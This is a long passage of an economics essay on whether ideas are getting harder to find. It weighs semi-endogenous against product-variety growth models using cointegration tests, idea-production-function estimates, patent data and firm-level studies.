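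| Hybrid | below 1 | between 0 and 1 | the growth of research effort, less some dilution |

When φ is below 1 and research effort grows as fast as the workforce, at rate n, long-run growth is

g_A = λ·(1 − κ)·n/(1 − φ)

The product-variety model needs both φ and κ to be exactly 1, which Jones calls a "double knife-edge". With a growing workforce, if κ were slightly below 1 and φ stayed at 1, growth would keep accelerating. If φ were slightly below 1 and κ stayed at 1, growth would slowly fade to zero. Howitt and Joonkyung Ha reply that fixing both values makes the model simpler and easier to refute. That is a fair point about testing, but it gives no reason to expect either value to be exactly 1.

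### What a cointegration test looks for

Two series that both rise for fifty years will look closely related even if neither affects the other. Cointegration is a stricter standard. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts without returning to a fixed average or trend, but some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. For example, petrol prices at two stations on the same street both drift with the price of oil, but the gap between them never stays wide for long. Economists describe a series that behaves like this gap as stationary.

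The two models imply different stable gaps. If A grows at a constant rate in a semi-endogenous model, θ·A^(−β)·I^λ must be constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log A = r·log I + constant

So TFP and research effort should be cointegrated, with r as the coefficient linking them. In the product-variety model, constant growth requires constant research effort per product. TFP then has no fixed relation to total effort, but the log of effort per product, log I − log Q, should be stationary.

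### Tests that favour product variety

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, a draft of their 2007 article, tested both predictions on US data for 1950–2000. The number of researchers kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. In a semi-endogenous model, that should eventually slow TFP growth, but TFP growth averaged 1.4% a year with no trend. This mismatch is different from the one Jones found. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, much as the product-variety model requires.

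The formal tests supported the same conclusion. Ha and Howitt found no cointegration between TFP and any of three measures of research effort, although the test statistic for one was 12.8, close to the 13.3 needed at the 10% level. All seven of their measures of effort per product were stationary. They acknowledge that failing to find cointegration in fifty years of data doesn't prove there is none.

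They also fitted each model to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used it to forecast productivity up to 2000 from actual research effort. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice as large as the other model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising. That comparison depends heavily on the end date, since the data stop during the acceleration of the 1990s. Over the full sample, neither model fitted much better than a straight line.

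When military and space research is left out, the growth rate of civilian researchers had no significant downward trend, and civilian R&D rose steadily as a share of GDP. Ha and Howitt concede that these trends fit the semi-endogenous model better. Their cointegration and forecasting tests still favoured the product-variety model, though civilian researchers as a share of employment no longer tested as stationary. They prefer to count all research because military and space projects made up over half of US R&D in some years and helped create the computer and aircraft industries. This is reasonable, but it means the simplest evidence for their model depends on including the Cold War build-up.

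Madsen (2008), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reached a similar conclusion with international data. Herzer (2020), in a review with the same main title, reports that Madsen found research effort and the proxies for the number of products moved together in the long run, in some estimates almost one for one. The evidence of a stable relation between TFP and research effort was relatively weak. In most of Madsen's regressions, TFP grew faster where effort per product was higher, but faster growth in research effort had no reliable effect. Saunoris and Payne (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, used US data for 1960–2007 and also favoured product variety.

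### Tests that favour semi-endogenous growth

Kruse-Andersen used longer US series and came to the opposite conclusion. The 2017 working paper covers 1953–2014 and tests for a long-run relation between TFP, research intensity and employment. If intensity is the share of workers in research, then intensity multiplied by employment is research effort, and the general equation with constant growth becomes

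log A = r·log(I/L) + r·(1 − κ)·log L + constant

The semi-endogenous model is the case in which both coefficients equal r. The working paper rejects the product-variety model in favour of the semi-endogenous one. It forecasts that growth in GDP per worker will settle between zero and 1.1% a year, a range from stagnation to a moderate slowdown.

*Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) extends the data to 2018. This version again rejects the fully endogenous model and forecasts a continuing slowdown, but it finds support for several alternatives, not just semi-endogenous growth. The results are also consistent with fishing out.

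Herzer's own tests cover the United States from 1981 to 2014 and 19 other OECD countries. TFP was cointegrated with the number of researchers, as the semi-endogenous model requires. The number of researchers was not cointegrated with employment, and researchers' share of employment drifted upwards in every country. The estimates imply an r of about 0.38 for the United States, compared with 0.27 from growth rates, and about 0.17 for the other countries.

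Herzer also reports a φ of 0.656 for the United States, but this figure is much less reliable than the estimate of r. It is based on how quickly TFP returns to its long-run relation with research effort. In these data, TFP closes about a third of the gap each year. Herzer treats that speed as β, but in the idea production function it is β multiplied by the growth rate of A. With growth at 1% a year, a β of 0.34 would close only about 0.3% of the gap annually. The fast adjustment Herzer finds probably reflects recoveries from recessions. This mistake cancels out of the estimate of r, which is a ratio.

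Of the 17 earlier studies that Herzer reviews, nine favour product variety models, three favour a hybrid, and only one favours semi-endogenous growth. The results of three others fit none of the models, and one study counts against semi-endogenous growth without supporting product variety. Because the studies share many weaknesses, the count is weak evidence about which model is right.

### Why the verdicts differ

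Fifty years of data may be too little to distinguish a semi-endogenous model from a product-variety model. Suppose a semi-endogenous economy has β = 3 and λ = 0.9, so that r is 0.3, and its TFP is growing at 1.4% a year. If the growth of research effort falls steadily from 7% to 2% over fifty years, roughly as it did in the United States, TFP growth first rises to about 1.6% and then falls to about 1.2%. It would eventually reach 0.6% if research effort kept growing at 2%. After the same fifty years, a product-variety economy with constant effort per product would still be growing at 1.4%, and ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide the difference of about 0.2 points.

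Ha and Howitt accept that slow adjustment might explain their results, but object that if adjustment is that slow, the semi-endogenous model's long-run predictions can't be tested on existing data and have little relevance for policy. They are right about the testing, but their policy point is weaker. The models differ about what a permanent research subsidy would achieve, and a government deciding now whether to adopt one needs to know that.

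It is even harder to tell φ = 1 from a φ slightly below it. Suppose effort per product is constant and growth starts at 2% a year. Growth stays at 2% if φ = 1, and is still 1.8% after fifty years if φ = 0.9, although in that case it will eventually approach zero. Ha and Howitt's fits show that the data constrain φ only weakly. The best-fitting φ was −5.2 when they required the semi-endogenous model to match average productivity growth, but at the limit of φ = 1 when they required it to pass through the actual figures for 1953 and 2000.

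The results also depend on the proxy for effort per product, because nobody has a count of all the products in an economy. Researchers' share of US employment roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, while R&D spending as a share of GDP changed much less. With λ = 1, the product-variety model predicts that growth would triple based on the first measure and change little based on the second. Christopher Laincz and Peretto used the number of business establishments as a proxy for the number of products. They concluded that research workers per establishment had no trend, although Herzer notes that one of their tests did not confirm this. An establishment can make many products, so this proxy is no closer to a direct count. The results also depend on how research effort itself is measured. When Herzer replaced the number of researchers with R&D spending adjusted for general inflation, the data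 supported neither model.

Technical settings can decide the outcome as well. A standard test for whether a series is stationary requires the economist to choose how many past changes to allow for. Herzer applied it to the US research share that had tripled. The test classified the share as stationary when he allowed for one past change, but not when he allowed for four. A tripling over four decades is hard to describe as a return to a fixed average, so the test's sensitivity to that choice is a good reason to distrust Ha and Howitt's finding that all seven of their measures were stationary.

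Gaps in the data make it harder to find support for the semi-endogenous model. Several studies filled in missing years of research effort by drawing a smooth line between the years they had. If the true numbers moved differently, a real long-run relation between research effort and TFP may not show up. Herzer avoided filled-in data, which left only 34 yearly observations for the United States.

The time series firmly reject Romer's original model but give only weak grounds for choosing between its successors. The best aggregate evidence against the product-variety model is the long rise in researchers' share of employment, and this evidence does not depend on a cointegration test. The model's strongest support is the flat ratio of R&D to GDP.

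### Whether single products settle the question

Bloom and colleagues turned to single products to test the product-variety explanation, and found that research productivity fell for chips and for most crops.

This is strong evidence against φ = 1 for the products studied. With φ and λ both equal to 1, 18 times as much chip research should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast, but the growth rate stayed the same. "Chips" now covers many products, from memory to phone processors, but this would restore constant returns only if the number of separate products had also risen 18-fold. Even that might not be enough, since advances in manufacturing raise the density of many kinds of chip at once.

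The product-level results don't show that κ is zero. New products may still dilute research effort even if φ is below 1, as in the hybrid model, and then dividing TFP growth by the growth of total effort understates λ/β. The correct formula on a path of constant growth is

λ/β = g_A/(g_I − κ·g_L)

where g_L is the growth rate of the workforce. With the postwar US figures of 1.41% for g_A and 5.15% for g_I, a workforce growing at 1.5% a year and κ = 0.5, λ/β is 0.32 instead of 0.27.

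Which figure applies to automated research depends on why the number of products grows. If it depends on how many people can start firms, machines could expand research without spreading it over more products, and 0.32 would be the right figure. If it depends on the size of the market, as some product-variety models assume, an automated economy that produced more would also spread its research over more products.

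## Separating the help from past knowledge from the cost of crowding

Long-run growth forecasts require only the ratio r, not separate values of φ (the effect of past knowledge on research) and λ (the return to simultaneous effort). But λ determines how much faster ideas arrive immediately after a sudden increase in research, which automation might cause. If effort rose tenfold overnight, growth would at first rise tenfold with λ = 1, but only about 1.6-fold with λ = 0.2.

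### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

In logarithms, the growth-rate equation is

log g_A = log θ − β·log A + λ·log I

If A and I both grow exponentially, log A and log I are straight lines over time. A higher λ increases the growth that comes from rising effort, but a proportionally higher β cancels the increase. With postwar US growth rates of 1.41% a year for TFP and 5.15% for research effort, any pair of values with β = 3.65·λ fits equally well. One such pair is λ = 1 and φ = −2.65, which implies severe fishing out and no duplication. Another is λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.27, where past ideas help but researchers mostly repeat one another's work.

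We can distinguish these economies only when they depart from steady growth. If research effort stopped growing, TFP growth would fall from 1.41% to about 0.7% within twenty years with λ = 1, but only to about 1.2% with λ = 0.2.

US research effort has instead kept rising alongside TFP. Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between the two series in the data of Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for estimating β and λ separately by 1 − ρ², which here is about 0.05. The 67 yearly observations from 1948 to 2014 therefore count as about three. With a correlation of 0.9, they would have counted as about 13. This problem, called multicollinearity, does little harm to estimates of r itself.

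### Regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation

Erdil and colleagues set out three methods that are more demanding than the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other. The equation has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so even without noise an economist needs growth rates for at least three periods. Random variation in growth adds at least one more unknown.

Linear regression is the simplest of the three methods. The logarithmic equation above is already in the right form, with log A and log I as the explanatory variables. But the logarithm of a growth rate exists only if growth is positive, so the method fails for any series that sometimes falls, such as US TFP, which fell between 1976 and 1983. Measuring growth over longer intervals can remove the negative values, but the approximation behind the regression works best when research effort changes little within each interval.

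Maximum likelihood avoids this by including chance in the model. The economist writes down an equation for how A moves, including random shocks, and finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. One such equation is

dA/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ·dt + σ·A^(−β/2)·I^(λ/2)·dW

The first term on the right is the usual growth rate, dW is a random shock, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. More research has the same effect as letting more time pass. If θ·A^(−β)·I^λ doubles, expected growth doubles and the typical shock becomes √2 times as large, as it would over a period twice as long. A negative shock can outweigh the expected growth, so A can fall.

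Erdil and colleagues expect maximum likelihood to perform best when there is plenty of data and the model of the shocks is good. The second condition is hard to meet. The estimates of β, λ and r can change substantially depending on whether researchers working at the same time are assumed to share the same good or bad luck or to each have their own. A series with sudden jumps, such as the strength of chess software, needs yet another model of the shocks. When economists are unsure how to model the shocks and the series never falls, regression may be the safer choice.

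Bayesian estimation uses the same kind of model but adds a prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value was before seeing the data. It gives an answer even with fewer observations than parameters, so it suits fields with short records. With plenty of data, the results approach those of maximum likelihood. Erdil and colleagues recommend broad priors and warn against choosing one after looking at the data, because that would count the same evidence twice. Multicollinearity also affects Bayesian estimates. On the US series, the data would narrow down r, but the estimate of λ would depend heavily on the prior.

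### The US estimate, and whether research matters at all

Because US TFP sometimes fell, Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood. They estimate β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82). The central value of φ is therefore −4.4, with a rough 95% range of −9.3 to 0.5. The corresponding range for λ is −0.3 to 2.9, which includes complete duplication, no duplication, and researchers making one another more productive.

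The estimate of r, 0.245, is much firmer. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model 100 times using a bootstrap, which simulates how much the estimates would vary by chance. λ was negative in six of the runs, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Without those six, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. The simpler estimates of 0.27 and 0.32 are both well within the margin of error. Leaving out the negative values is sensible, but it assumes that research helps, which these data do not establish.

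The fit can't reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that measured research has no effect on TFP. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without research effort, gives a p-value of 0.13, and the bootstrap suggests about 0.06, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the US data are only weak evidence that this measure of research influences TFP, and that this strengthens the complaint by Guzey and co-authors about how Bloom and colleagues chose their research series.

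The US series can't establish by itself that research drives growth, and the finding that β is well above zero depends on assuming that it does. If λ were 0, TFP would grow for reasons unrelated to measured research, and a roughly constant growth rate would suggest a β near zero however many researchers the country hired.

But the test is only weak evidence for λ = 0. With a standard error of 0.82, it would fail to detect a true λ of 1 about three-quarters of the time. The result also doesn't support Romer's original model, which predicts that growth should have risen nearly 30-fold along with research effort. And there is other evidence that research raises productivity. For example, De Souza and colleagues found that foreign TFP responds to unexpected changes in US government funding.

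### Why patents give a φ near 1

Studies that measure ideas with patents get very different results. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000) uses patents from OECD countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists their estimates alongside those of other studies. *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity* (Abdih and Joutz, 2006) uses US patent applications from 1948 to 1997. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) instead studies how the arrival of refugees after the Second World War affected local economies in West Germany.

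| Study | Measure of ideas | λ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekerdt and Wu, before adjusting for ability | US TFP | 1 (assumed) | −0.8 |
| Bloom and colleagues, GDP per person as the wage | US TFP | 1 (assumed) | −1.6 |
| Bloom and colleagues, main estimate | US TFP | 1 (assumed) | −2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | US TFP | 1.33 | −4.4 |
| Jones 2002, regression | US TFP | 1 (assumed) | −4.6 |
| Porter and Stern, main estimates | Patents, OECD | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
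| Porter and Stern, with international spillovers | Patents, OECD | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Porter and Stern, with spillovers by region, language and trade | Patents, OECD | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Abdih and Joutz | Patents, US | 0.21 | 1.44 |
| Peters | Local productivity, West Germany | – | 0.88 |

Much of the gap comes from the units. Suppose a 1% larger stock of patents raises TFP by k%, so that A is proportional to P^k, where P is the stock of patents. TFP then grows k times as fast as the stock of patents. Substituting this into the equation for patents leaves λ unchanged and gives

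β (in TFP) = β (in patents)/k
r (in TFP) = k·r (in patents)

Abdih and Joutz estimate k at about 0.11, and Porter and Stern estimate it at about 0.1 for the OECD. At the low end of Porter and Stern's main estimates, which use patents to measure ideas, φ is 0.84 and λ is 0.39, so β is 0.16 and r is 2.4. If we use TFP to measure ideas instead, with k = 0.1, β is 1.6, φ is −0.6 and r is 0.24, which is close to the 0.27 from US growth rates. A patent-based φ near 1 and a negative TFP-based φ can therefore both be right.

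The match could be partly luck, since the two low values may come from different regressions. The estimate of k is also very imprecise. Its standard error in Abdih and Joutz's data is 0.14, larger than the estimate itself, so the data are consistent with patents having no effect on TFP.

They suggest that new knowledge spreads slowly through the economy, so past discoveries help researchers much more than they raise measured productivity. On this view, the weak link Jones found in 1995 between researcher numbers and TFP growth doesn't show that past knowledge does little to help researchers. This reading is reasonable, but a forecast of income depends on the effect on TFP, so large spillovers between patents matter for it only as far as patents raise productivity.

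Mixing the two units can seriously distort a forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate their growth model with a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.4, in line with their survey of mostly patent-based studies, but A in their model is a multiplier on labour. Before any contribution from research equipment, those values imply an r of 0.8, two to three times what US growth rates suggest.

### The problem with a φ above 1

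No choice of units can reconcile a φ of 1.44 with the TFP estimates, because that φ makes β negative, and dividing by a positive k leaves it negative. Taken literally, a φ of 1.44 implies that growth in knowledge would accelerate without limit even if the number of researchers never rose again.

The full equation that Abdih and Joutz estimate is less dramatic, because it includes a time trend:

log(new US patents) = 1.44·log(stock of patents) + 0.21·log(researchers) − 0.023·(years)

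With the stock of patents and the number of researchers held fixed, patent applications fall by 2.3% a year. Abdih and Joutz attribute this trend to the number of researchers growing much faster than patent applications. They add that it fits earlier work by Zvi Griliches, who found a similar trend and thought the rising cost of dealing with the patent system had made inventors less inclined to patent their discoveries. If Griliches's explanation applies here, 1.44 may be a fair estimate of how much past knowledge helps. But the trend could equally reflect ideas getting harder to find, since the stock of patents also rose over the period and a regression can't easily separate the effect of that rise from a time trend. US patent applications grew by 1.7% a year, the stock by 1.9% and the number of researchers by 4.3%. Without a trend, and with λ still at 0.21, those averages would imply a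 φ of only about 0.4.

When Abdih and Joutz counted only domestic patents in the stock, instead of all patents filed in the United States, their estimate of φ dropped to 1. They attribute the difference to the larger pool of knowledge researchers can draw on when the stock includes foreign inventions.

The way economists build the stock also pushes the estimate of φ towards 1. They add up past applications and, in this case, write off 15% of the total each year. Suppose inventors file 100 applications a year, so the stock settles at about 667. If a change in the law then doubles filings by making patenting easier, the stock eventually doubles too, to about 1,333. New patents have risen in proportion to the stock, just as they would with φ = 1, although nobody's research has benefited from anyone else's. Abdih and Joutz got similar results with lower write-off rates, but a lower rate doesn't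 remove the problem.

US data carry a real risk of distortion because patent applications began rising by 5.1% a year around 1985. Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner attribute much of the surge to changes in the courts and the patent office that made weak patents easier to get. Abdih and Joutz argue that the surge mostly reflects real innovation, citing new high-technology firms and better management of research. They also allow for a one-off shift in patenting after 1985, which should remove part of any distortion.

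### Averages across published studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and tests which of their features are associated with high or low estimates. One meta-analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), found that the average published φ is below 1 but close to it. Estimates tend to be lower when studies measure the stock of knowledge with something other than patents, which fits the contrast in the table. They also tend to be lower in studies that cover only rich countries or that look at regions, and higher in studies that allow for foreign research.

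An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), reported that the confidence interval for the average extends above 1, so the pooled estimates don't exclude Romer's value. Neves and Sequeira concluded only that economists can't dismiss semi-endogenous growth, even though most recent studies favoured the product-variety models.

For crowding, Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, found an average λ of about 0.2, so doubling the number of researchers would increase the flow of new ideas by only about 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results are not a fair sample of all the results economists get. If the missing results are mostly small or insignificant, as is usual, the true average is even lower.

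An average λ of 0.2 is far below the value of 1 that most of the TFP studies assume. Many of the underlying estimates come from comparing firms' patents with their R&D spending. The studies that Besiroglu and colleagues list give values from 0.12 to 0.56. Such comparisons are an imperfect guide to duplication across an economy. When one firm expands its research and its rivals don't, it may win more patent races at their expense, which would make λ look too high. Errors in recorded R&D make λ look too low, because some of the recorded changes in spending never happened and so produced no change in patents.

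Combining the two averages to calculate r would be a mistake. If λ is 0.2, r is 1 with a φ of 0.8, 2 with a φ of 0.9 and 4 with a φ of 0.95, and all three values of φ could be described as "close to one". Within any one study, a higher estimate of λ also usually comes with a lower estimate of φ, so little can be learned about one from an average of the other. And since most of these studies use patents, the result would still need to be multiplied by k.

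### When good prospects attract researchers

Both meta-analyses found that studies using instrumental variables tend to report a higher λ and a lower φ than other studies. This technique relies only on changes in the inputs that have some outside cause. Ordinary estimates may therefore overstate how much past knowledge helps and understate how much additional researchers contribute.

The outside cause matters because researchers choose what to work on. Suppose two fields have the same stock of ideas and λ is 0.5 in both, but one has prospects twice as good, so its θ is twice as high. If that field attracts four times as many researchers, it produces 2 × 4^0.5 = 4 times as many ideas. An economist who can't observe the prospects will see four times as many researchers producing four times as many ideas, and will estimate that λ is 1.

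The bias can also go the other way. Companies may spend more on research because progress has become harder. Suppose λ is 0.5, the prospects halve, and firms quadruple their research in response. The flow of ideas stays the same, so the economist would estimate that λ is 0 and the extra researchers achieved nothing.

Lasting differences between countries can also bias estimates of φ. A country with good universities and strong patent protection probably filed many patents in the past and still files many today. A comparison between countries that doesn't control for those advantages will mistake their effect on today's patents for an effect of the existing stock, which makes the estimate of φ too high.

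Abdih and Joutz found direct evidence that research effort responds to results. When patent applications rise above their long-run relation with the patent stock and the number of researchers, growth in the number of researchers slows the following year. An estimate that treats the number of researchers as unaffected by results is therefore biased. To avoid this, they estimated equations for patents, the patent stock, researchers and TFP together, so that each can respond to past values of the others. This accounts for reactions to past results, but not for researchers who enter a field because they can see a breakthrough coming.

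### What a natural experiment would need

A convincing natural experiment would change research effort for a reason unrelated to the prospects for discovery, and economists would have to follow the results for a long time. Suppose US research effort suddenly doubles relative to its trend and stays there. In both of the economies described at the start of this section, r is 0.27, so TFP eventually rises to about 21% above its old path. With λ = 1, growth jumps from 1.4% to 2.8%, and TFP makes half of the gain in about ten years. With λ = 0.2, growth rises only to 1.6%, and half of the gain takes more than sixty years. Economists could therefore estimate λ from the initial jump in growth and r from the eventual gain in TFP.

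The settlement of expelled Germans in West Germany comes close in some respects. About 8 million people arrived after the war and raised the population by almost 20%, for reasons unrelated to the prospects for local research. Peters compared counties that received more refugees with those that received fewer, and found large and lasting effects on population, manufacturing employment and income per person. He used these effects to estimate a growth model in the tradition of Romer's and obtained the φ of 0.88.

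Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in a comment on *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, disputed the income estimates using newly digitised data on output per worker. Peters (2024), in *Update regarding data source*, accepted that the original paper had not defined its productivity measures clearly enough and explained that the preferred one was GDP per person working in a county. Since the income effects help determine φ, doubts about them also apply to the figure of 0.88.

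Even if the income estimates are correct, they reflect a change in the number of workers and customers, not researchers in particular. Larger local markets can attract firms and raise productivity without any change in how hard ideas are to find. Comparing counties also leaves out any benefit that reached all of them equally, and it can count activity that moved between counties as growth. A φ of 0.88 may therefore describe local development well without being the right value for a country or the world.

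Other episodes change research more directly but have different weaknesses. De Souza and colleagues studied shifts in US government funding that had an outside cause. But they measured the effect after twelve years, and a 5% rise in TFP by then could be most of a small permanent gain or the early part of a large one. Denmark's 2002 expansion of doctoral places raised the number of researchers through policy, but it also appears to have lowered their average ability.

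Any such study also needs a comparison group that the additional research doesn't reach, which is hard to find when ideas cross borders. Choosing an outcome to measure is hard too. Patents respond within a few years, but converting them into productivity requires a reliable value of k. Using TFP avoids that conversion, but its ordinary fluctuations could hide the effect of all but the largest changes in research.

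## Checking the result against firm and country panels

National data show research effort rising without a matching rise in growth, but they don't show why. Researchers may be finding fewer ideas, or plenty of ideas that each add less to output, or something unrelated to research may be holding growth back. Data on individual firms can help separate these explanations because they record what a company spends on research, what it patents and how fast it grows.

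### Four tests on American firms

Fort and colleagues matched patents to every private nonfarm business with employees in the United States from 1977 to 2021. R&D spending in their data roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which is the familiar puzzle. They tested four possible meanings of "ideas are getting harder to find."

| Ideas are getting harder to find if | Result |
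|---|---|
| each R&D dollar produces fewer patents | Patents per dollar rose about 1.5-fold |
| raising a firm's R&D by 1% adds a smaller percentage to its patents | The percentage rose from 0.26 to 0.48 |
| firms patent less after allowing for their R&D | Significant declines in 2 of 18 specifications |
| growth in a firm's patents goes with less growth in its output | The link was steady or grew stronger |

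Ideas were measured by the number of patents, by citations from other firms, and by "breakthroughs", which are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

The first result depends on which firms the data include. Among publicly listed companies, patents per R&D dollar fell over the period, as earlier studies had found. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even among these companies. But listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, so a study of either group alone misses a growing part of American invention.

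Fort and colleagues adjusted R&D spending for general inflation rather than for researchers' wages. This adjustment makes the amount of research seem to grow faster, so it can't explain why patents per dollar rose. The government's R&D surveys are a bigger worry because they covered only manufacturers until 1992, so some of the rise could come from changes in which firms they reached.

The second test compared each firm with itself over time. The elasticity of patents to R&D is the percentage rise in a firm's patents that goes with a 1% rise in its R&D stock. At an elasticity of 0.26, a firm has about 2.5% more patents when its R&D stock is 10% larger, and at 0.48 it has about 4.7% more. The appendix gives 0.51 for the last period. Other versions of the test replaced R&D spending with payroll at R&D laboratories, payroll at professional and management offices, or total payroll. The elasticities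 were flat or rising in almost every version.

These estimates are not causal, because a promising discovery can lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more. Fort and colleagues reply that this bias would have to grow over time to produce a rising elasticity, which would be odd if good opportunities were becoming scarce. Their reply is reasonable, but the elasticity could also rise if firms began to patent their findings more readily.

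The third test regresses patents on each firm's R&D, with a separate effect for each five-year period. These effects show whether firms in general patented more or less than their research would predict. The test has 18 versions, which pair each of three measures of patents with four measures of research for all firms and two for listed firms. The period effects fell significantly and steadily in two versions. Both used the simple number of patents, one with R&D spending as the measure of research and the other with total payroll.

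The count of two in 18 is less informative than it looks, because the elasticity also changes between periods. Suppose a firm with $1 million of R&D gets 10 patents in both the first and the last period, while the elasticity rises from 0.26 to 0.48. If R&D enters the regression in dollars, the period effect must fall 21-fold to keep the prediction at 10, but if R&D enters in millions of dollars, the period effect doesn't change. The trend in the period effects therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

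It is more useful to compare actual patenting with the amount that firms' R&D predicts. The number of patents grew much more slowly than R&D spending predicted, which Fort and colleagues accept as some support for the idea that patents are getting harder to find. Citations did not fall short of the prediction, and breakthroughs fell short only in the second half of the period.

### What one firm's elasticity can show

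The elasticity in the second test is closer to λ than to φ. All firms can draw on the same stock of ideas in a given year, so the period effects absorb changes in that stock. The elasticity therefore measures only how a firm's patents respond to its own research, with the stock of ideas held fixed.

It can therefore stay constant while ideas become much harder to find. For example, an economy could have 100 ideas, a φ of −2, a β of 3, and 100 identical firms with 10 researchers each. Each firm finds 0.02 ideas a year, so the economy finds 2 and grows by 2%. A firm's output of ideas rises with the square root of its research, so a firm that quadruples its research to 40 people finds 0.04 ideas a year.

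Once the stock of ideas has doubled to 200, a firm with 10 researchers finds only 0.005 ideas a year, and the economy grows by 0.25%. A firm that quadruples its research finds 0.01, twice as many, so the elasticity is still 0.5. But every firm would need 64 times as many researchers to get the economy back to 2% growth.

In a regression like the one Fort and colleagues use, the fall from 0.02 to 0.005 would appear in the period effects. Those effects therefore reflect φ, but they also absorb changes in patent law and public research funding, and the arrival of new fields such as the internet. The part of the regression that isolates a firm's own research provides little information about φ.

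The elasticity isn't a reliable estimate of λ for the whole economy either, because a firm that expands its research alone may win patents at its rivals' expense.

### Growth that patents don't explain

The fourth test is whether firms that add patents faster also grow faster. In 1977–82, if a firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker also grew 1.2 points more. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. If firms had simply been patenting more trivial inventions, this link should have weakened.

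By contrast, after accounting for firms' patents, size and age, growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its 1977–82 level.

Fort and colleagues also split the total sales growth of patenting firms into parts. "Other factors" in the table are period effects and changes in firm size and age.

| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | From other factors |
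|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5% | 1% | 9% | −15% |
| 1982–87 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| 1987–92 | 27% | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| 1992–97 | 11% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2002–07 | 10% | 3% | −1% | 8% |
| 2007–12 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
| 2012–17 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |

Patents made a positive contribution in every period, while the contribution of the other factors turned negative after 2007. The paper's title, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, refers to this contrast. The peak in 1987–92 is partly due to the addition of finance, insurance and real estate to the sales data.

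Even so, the contribution from patents grew more slowly than research. It added up to about 8% over the first twenty years and 11% over the next twenty, or about 1.4 times as much. If R&D spending grew steadily over the period, its average was about 1.8 times as high in the second half. The comparison is rough because the published figures are rounded, but it suggests that growth from patents per unit of research fell somewhat, though much less than total growth per unit of research.

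The paper doesn't establish what held back the rest of growth. Firms may be learning less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Companies may also be inventing in the United States but producing and booking their profits abroad, where the data don't count their sales. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, adding researchers may not be enough to speed up growth, a concern that Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises about AI researchers.

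Research money may also have gone increasingly to the wrong firms. Lehr (2026), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, found large, lasting differences in the returns listed US firms earn on R&D. If one firm earns far more from an extra dollar of research than another, moving money to the first should raise growth. Lehr estimates that this misallocation lowered productivity growth by 11% between 1975 and 2014, and that its increase explains 32% of the growth slowdown. Worsening misallocation would reduce measured research productivity even if good ideas had not become scarcer.

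### Rising returns and faster obsolescence

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang linked R&D directly to productivity, without using patents, in census data on American factories from 1976 to 2018. Doubling a firm's R&D was associated with about 0.7% higher total factor productivity at its factories in the first period and 1.3% in the last. This association still strengthened over time when they compared each factory only with itself, and when they used changes in research tax credits to predict R&D.

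The return per dollar is the elasticity multiplied by the ratio of a firm's revenue to its R&D stock. Assuming the stock loses 15% of its value each year, the return rose from 8.8% in 1976–91 to 23.5% in 2008–18. These are gross returns, which don't subtract the value lost as research becomes obsolete.

Ando and his coauthors think obsolescence has sped up. A firm should keep investing in R&D until the return just covers the cost, so returns can stay higher only if the cost has also risen. But interest rates fell, tax treatment became more generous and scientists' relative wages dropped slightly, so they attribute the higher cost to faster obsolescence. They also found that firms cut their own R&D more sharply than before when rivals invested more. From that response they estimate that the yearly loss of value rose from about 12% to 32%.

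Such a change would make it much more expensive to maintain a stock of useful research. A firm that spends $40 million a year can sustain an R&D stock of about $333 million if 12% becomes obsolete each year, but only $125 million if 32% does. More of its research would then go into replacing products, and less into adding to what it already has. But the idea behind a replaced product may still help other inventors, so the economy may lose less than the firm.

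The paper's figures don't clearly support its suggestion that net returns may have stayed about the same. Subtracting each period's estimated obsolescence rate from its gross return gives a net return of about −5% at the start and nearly 20% at the end. Firms are unlikely to have lost money on research for fifteen years, so the estimated levels are probably unreliable. The evidence for rising gross returns is stronger, because they rose under every fixed obsolescence rate from 10% to 30%.

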